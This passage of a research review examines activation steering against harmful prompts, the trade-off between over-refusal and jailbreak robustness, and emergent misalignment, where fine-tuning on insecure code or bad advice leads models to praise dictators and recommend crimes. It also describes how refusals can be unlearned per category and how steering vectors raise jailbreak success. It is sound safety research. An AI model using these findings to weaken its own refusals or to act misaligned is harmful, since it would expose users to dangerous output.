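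For each category k, CAM-Steer stores the average activation of harmless prompts and of harmful ones, both rescaled to length 1. Call these s_k and u_k, and let z be the current activation at length 1. The evidence for category k is

m_k = z·u_k − z·s_k

CAM-Steer converts m_k into a risk score w_k between 0 and 1. The score is 0 until m_k exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless calibration prompts, and it reaches 1 at the median for harmful prompts in the category. The system then mixes the category directions in proportion to their scores and rotates the activation towards the mixture, keeping the activation's length the same. Higher scores give a larger rotation, and the activation doesn't change if every score is 0.

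The table shows the average share of harmful prompts that each version handled safely.

| Version | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.4% | 72.4% | 94.4% |
| One detector, one direction | 88.0% | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| Seven detectors, equal mix of directions | 91.9% | 90.1% | 96.2% |
| Seven detectors, direction with highest score | 93.1% | 90.6% | 97.3% |
| Full CAM-Steer | 93.8% | 92.7% | 97.5% |

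The version with one detector and one direction achieves 76% of the full improvement in Llama, 58% in Gemma and only 21% in Qwen. Categories therefore add to the improvement, at least in Qwen and Llama. The gaps in Gemma are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

The equal mix still uses seven detectors to decide when and how far to steer, but it weights the seven directions equally, so it steers roughly along a pooled direction. In Qwen, moving from one detector to this version adds 3.9 percentage points, and choosing the directions by risk adds another 1.9. In Llama, the two steps add 2.1 and 2.6 points. Much of the benefit of category-specific steering therefore comes from the detectors rather than the directions.

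How a gate works can matter more than whether it uses categories. In the same tests on Llama, AlphaSteer reached 77.1%, almost 11 points below a version of CAM-Steer with one detector and one direction. The full CAM-Steer scored only 4.8 points above that version. AlphaSteer and CAM-Steer also differ in how they move the activation and in the examples they need, so the gate may not account for the whole gap between them.

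Steering strength is another possible confound. Replacing the rotation with simple addition lowered CAM-Steer's score by 6.4 points in Qwen and 9.2 in Llama, more than pooling the categories did. But the addition moved the activation by only 0.5 times its own length, while a rotation of 150 degrees, the largest that CAM-Steer allows, moves it by 1.93 times. When Wang and colleagues matched the size of the movement, addition lowered the score by 1.6 points in Qwen and 2.4 in Llama.

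No study has yet compared pooled and separate directions on over-refusal. CAM-Steer reports results for its one-direction version only on harmful prompts. On six general benchmarks, its full system steered none of the harmless inputs in Qwen, 3.8% in Llama and 16.2% in Gemma. A single detector might do as well or better, since each extra detector can add false alarms. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares a global refusal direction with and without CAST's gate for each harm category, but its baselines don't include a gated set of category directions. AlphaSteer isolates the effect of the gate but not that of using separate categories, and the main SafeSteer experiments isolate neither.

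The evidence that category-specific steering reduces over-refusal is therefore weaker than the evidence for gates. A direct test would use a two-way gate with the same probe throughout and compare a pooled direction with category directions on harmless prompts from each subject. Both designs would also need to refuse the same number of harmful prompts.

### Lower over-refusal, weaker protection against jailbreaks

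A method can reduce over-refusal and still pass ordinary safety tests while making jailbreaks easier. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways of steering models away from needless refusals. They distinguish three kinds of *specificity*, meaning how well an intervention leaves other behaviour alone:

- General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities, such as maths.
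- Control specificity concerns closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests.
- Robust specificity concerns whether that related behaviour also survives unfamiliar or adversarial prompts.

One of the five methods, partial orthogonalisation, is meant to separate needless refusals from justified ones. It computes one direction from harmless prompts that sound harmful and another from harmful prompts, each compared with ordinary harmless prompts. It then takes the part of the first direction that is perpendicular to the second, as in the opening section's formula for r_c, and removes that part from the model's activations.

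To test robustness, Goyal and Daumé combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for partial orthogonalisation, before and after steering. The last two columns give the share of replies that a safety classifier did not mark as harmful.

| Model | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | Harmful requests: safe replies | With jailbreaks: safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
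| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

Protection against jailbreaks fell in all four models, though an operator who checked only the first two results would consider the method safe, and even beneficial in three of them. The other methods showed the same pattern, with losses of 5 to 30 percentage points. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one method cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the training examples made little difference.

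The activations suggest why. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak prompt moves the activation of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones, so steering that makes the model answer more harmless prompts also affects disguised harmful ones. The threshold model shows how ordinary tests could miss this. Suppose refusal scores have a standard deviation of 1, with means of 1 for alarming but harmless prompts, 5 for plain harmful requests and 2 for disguised ones. The model refuses when the score exceeds 2. Steering that lowers every score by 1 has these effects:

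| Prompts | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming but harmless | 16% | 2% |
| Harmful, plain | 99.9% | 98% |
| Harmful, disguised | 50% | 16% |

The change lets through many more disguised harmful requests because they are close to the refusal threshold. It hardly affects plain harmful requests, which are far above it.

Goyal and Daumé also observe that larger reductions in over-refusal often come with larger losses of robustness. This pattern holds better when comparing methods than when comparing models. With partial orthogonalisation, the 3-billion-parameter Llama answered 28 percentage points more of the harmless prompts that sound alarming and lost 9 points of jailbreak protection. The larger Llama answered only 9 points more of those prompts but lost 25 points of protection. It started with much weaker protection, so more of its disguised requests may have been near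 the threshold for refusal.

None of the five methods has a gate. A gate could help if it detected disguised requests, but one that reads the same activations may misclassify them as harmless. If AlphaSteer misses a jailbreak, it does little and leaves the model's own safeguards in place, whereas a two-way gate that makes the same mistake steers the model away from refusal and weakens those safeguards further. The 89.45% refusal rate listed for Alagharu and colleagues on adversarial harmful prompts suggests that their probe catches most such attacks. Researchers would need to compare refusal rates with and without steering on the prompts it misses to check whether steering makes those attacks more likely to succeed. Reading harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction, as Latent Guard does, might help gates miss fewer of them.

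## Does changing one harm change the others?

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, is a separate way to test whether harms share internal structure. The researcher chooses the examples but not which parts of the model change. If training on one narrow harm makes the model behave worse in unrelated areas, the harms probably depend on some of the same structure inside the model.

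### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it affected 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Most of the misalignment disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

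Several things could cause such a spread, and more than one may be at work.

| Possible cause | What fine-tuning changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared harm concept | A component that all harmful output uses | Disabling the component prevents the spread |
| Shared persona | The kind of character whose words the model imitates | The spread depends on the apparent motive behind the examples |
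| Shared refusal mechanism | The model's readiness to decline | Models never trained to refuse show little spread |
| Coarse training data | More than intended, because the examples don't show where the behaviour should stop | Good examples from other areas contain the spread |

The security-course result favours the persona explanation, since the code stayed the same and only the apparent motive changed. But Nadaf did not find the same difference in Qwen 2.5 14B. After training on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

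### Directions that transfer between datasets

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that could explain the spread of misalignment by taking the difference between a fine-tuned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that adding this direction to an ordinary model made it misaligned. Removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned, including models trained on other datasets. The same method also found other directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

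Models trained on different datasets gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. The directions come from what the models write after fine-tuning, so the similarity is mostly between the resulting kinds of misbehaviour. It doesn't show that bad medical advice and bad financial advice look alike inside a model.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study how misalignment spreads. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any subject made it misaligned on 44 other prompts, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. They then compared the activations of about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most.

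Wang and colleagues named the most effective feature the "toxic persona" because it responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in models trained on insecure code or bad advice. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. That separation was not a strict test on unseen datasets, because they had ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models. But they report that any one of these models was enough to find the most relevant features.

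Some effects were more specific. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The results therefore fit a shared component with specific additions better than a single direction.

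The later paper *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) studied four open-weight models and found similar features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

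### A persona present before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona, traces of that persona should exist in the original model. Nadaf looked for them by running identical replies through Qwen 2.5 14B twice, with different system prompts. One prompt described the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so any difference in activations reflected the described speaker rather than the words of the reply. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four areas, including code. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped across areas, with an average squared cosine of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

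Removing the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the shared subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that an operator could prevent the misalignment from spreading while keeping the narrow change.

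Timing also mattered. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may have come from other parts of the model, or the later intervention may have been weaker.

### Why the general change is easier to learn

In a follow-up paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compare two possible outcomes of training a model on bad advice. The model may give bad advice only on the subject of the training data (the narrow outcome), or it may misbehave everywhere (the general outcome). They argue that the general outcome is easier to produce.

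The training examples alone can't explain why training favors general misbehavior. If every example concerns medicine, a model that misbehaves only on medical questions fits the data just as well as one that misbehaves on every question. But the general change adds the same vector to every activation, while the narrow change may also need a gate that detects medical questions. If the model already learned a suitable persona in pretraining, strengthening that persona is a quick way to make the bad answers more likely.

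*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives some support to this idea. It tested 29 learning schedules with one model and one dataset, and none fitted the training data at least as well while leaving the model better aligned in general.

Fine-tuning still has some chance of changing one harm without changing the others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved models during training and found that they learned the intended task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early could keep the task and avoid the misalignment. An operator who tries this needs to check the other harms as training proceeds.

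### The same content in a different format

The shared direction may depend on the format of the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from models trained on advice, on code and on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data from one format to another without changing its content.

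| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

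In Qwen, bad medical advice had more in common with harmless musical opinions than with the same medical advice written as code. A shared concept of harm can't easily explain this. A persona might explain it, if the medical and musical datasets both make the model imitate someone who likes to be perverse, but that persona would have to depend heavily on format. Changing the format also cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

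Removing a direction found with one dataset can make a model trained on another dataset more misaligned. OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The comparison did not include a random direction as a control, so removing any direction might have caused part of the increase.

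Li and colleagues also found that misalignment depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less harmful when the prompt's activations in the original model were further from those of the average training prompt (average rank correlation −0.73). When a system prompt told the model to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08 across four models. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on an evil persona. But the individual correlations in the system-prompt test ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and a persona that fine-tuning strengthens gradually may behave differently from one set by a system prompt.

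Most evidence for a shared direction comes from datasets with similar formats. For example, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that training on different harmful tasks changes a model's weights in similar directions, but the similar formats could be part of the reason.

### Models that barely change

Many models resist the spread from one harm to others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open-weight models and found consistent misalignment in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) benchmarked eight open-weight models. The two newest were the least affected, and Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no change on any dataset, but newer models were not consistently more resistant.

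In the benchmark, fine-tuning also made every model's answers less coherent. Some apparent misalignment may therefore come from general damage to the model, especially in the two models that lost more than five percentage points of capability. Results from GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 may not predict how a current model would respond to the same training.

### Losing refusals in one category

A weakened refusal mechanism is unlikely to be the main cause of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version about as misaligned as it made the ordinary one.

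Changing a model's refusals in one category can still make refusals more or less common in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or "safety", a broad category drawn from several public test sets. Their method lowers the probability of the model's own refusals without giving it harmful answers to imitate. The table shows refusal rates for Mistral 7B.

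| Requests | Before | Cybersecurity targeted | Safety targeted | Safety targeted, with examples from other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% | 94% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% | 18% |

Targeting cybersecurity mostly affected safety, while targeting safety affected nearly everything except toxicity. So leakage from fine-tuning can be asymmetric, unlike the cosine between two directions. This asymmetry probably reflects how broad the safety category is. Toxicity may seem more independent than it is, because its refusal score could fall considerably before refusals dropped below 100%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which needed a stronger form of training, targeting safety lowered toxicity refusals from 100% to 71%.

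The last column supports the explanation based on coarse training data. For that test, Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from the other categories and ordinary harmless requests to the training set. Refusals on cybersecurity recovered completely, but those on bias and privacy recovered only partly. When they instead fine-tuned the model on compliant answers, with the same kind of additions, safety refusals fell to 28% while bias refusals stayed at 96%. So it is possible to change one category of refusals without greatly changing another, at least in this model, if the training data include examples of the refusals to keep.

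Mushtaq and colleagues also compared directions in the original models. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to activations from safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with every category. This matches the pattern of lost refusals, but with only two targeted categories, it is a small test of whether overlap predicts how the loss spreads.

### Safety training that transfers

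Training on good examples from one area can repair misalignment learned in another. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same number of training steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so the retraining repaired its general misalignment better than this specific habit.

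*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar result with a grid of 12 harmful and 12 corrective datasets. Most corrective datasets left little misalignment, whichever harmful dataset had caused it. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment and recovery were very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so a quick recovery may not reflect a deep change.

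These experiments restore models that had already received safety training. Teaching refusals in one category and finding them in another is weaker evidence of a shared harm concept. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), models learned within about 100 steps to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts they had not seen in training, and they learned to give an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. A refusal that carries over to new prompts may therefore show only that the model has learned to repeat one reply.

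### Weights that several harms share

The strongest evidence for something common to different harms comes from removing weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave each weight W a score:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on a harmful reply, which rises as the reply becomes less probable, and ∂L/∂W is how fast L rises as the weight W increases. If W is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

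Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights greatly reduced harmful replies, even after the researchers disabled refusal. Removing weights found using malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. To keep the categories apart, the researchers excluded examples that fit both the category used to find the weights and the category being tested. After the removal, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers, so the shared weights seem to help write harmful replies rather than detect harm.

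The removal also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about financial advice. Shared weights may therefore give broad control over harmful output, but they don't prevent over-refusal.

Removing these weights before fine-tuning did not prevent emergent misalignment, so they do not explain it. Orgad and colleagues found that removing another small set did reduce it, and a set found with one kind of bad advice usually worked for another too. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, unlike those in Nadaf's experiment, so the general and narrow changes are at least partly separable. Writing harmful replies on request and becoming misaligned after fine-tuning also seem to depend on different parts of the model, although both involve components that several areas share.

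### Steering vectors with unrelated aims

Changing a trait unrelated to refusal can also affect safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness. Depending on the trait and the model, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without jailbreaks, the changes were usually below 15 points.

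They attribute this to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine between a vector and that direction correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on jailbreak success. Vectors that pointed towards refusal made the models safer, and those that pointed away made them less safe. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, the correlation was close to zero.

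The same overlap affected harmless requests. In the Qwen models, steering towards a self-awareness trait reduced false refusals, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. If a hateful opinion and refusal share part of their direction, steering away from the opinion to control one category of harm may also weaken refusals of other harmful requests.

If overlap with the refusal direction is the whole cause, removing it should solve the problem. Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, but this reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%. Refusal may involve several directions, or later layers may restore the component. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction is therefore a useful warning, but an operator still needs to test every category vector on harmful and harmless requests.

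### From bad advice to toxic language

The evidence from emergent misalignment applies only indirectly to toxic language, because slurs and profanity depend largely on particular words, while insecure code and bad financial advice can be polite. A model could use the same persona for several kinds of bad advice and still represent slurs and threats separately.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an experiment posted on a web forum, comes closer. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten with swearing. Two language models had screened the answers to exclude hostility, insults aimed at the reader and changes to the facts.

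The resulting model was crude but mostly harmless. Of the 75 answers that an automatic judge rated most misaligned, the author considered only 10 clearly malicious and another two selfish. A model trained on the original, polite answers gave no malicious answers. The judge marked down harmless swearing even when told to ignore it, so its scores alone would have greatly exaggerated how far the harm spread.

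Training on profanity did lead to some other harms. One answer insulted a user who had complained of boredom, and another used sexually abusive language to demand to know where a woman was. The screening should have kept such hostility out of the training data, so the model probably associated swearing with more aggressive speakers. This fits the GPT-2 cosines, in which obscenity was much closer to insult than to threat. However, the author did not score insults and threats separately. To measure how training on one harm affects the others, researchers could fine-tune separate copies of one model on profanity, slurs and threats in matching formats, and score each copy's answers for all three.
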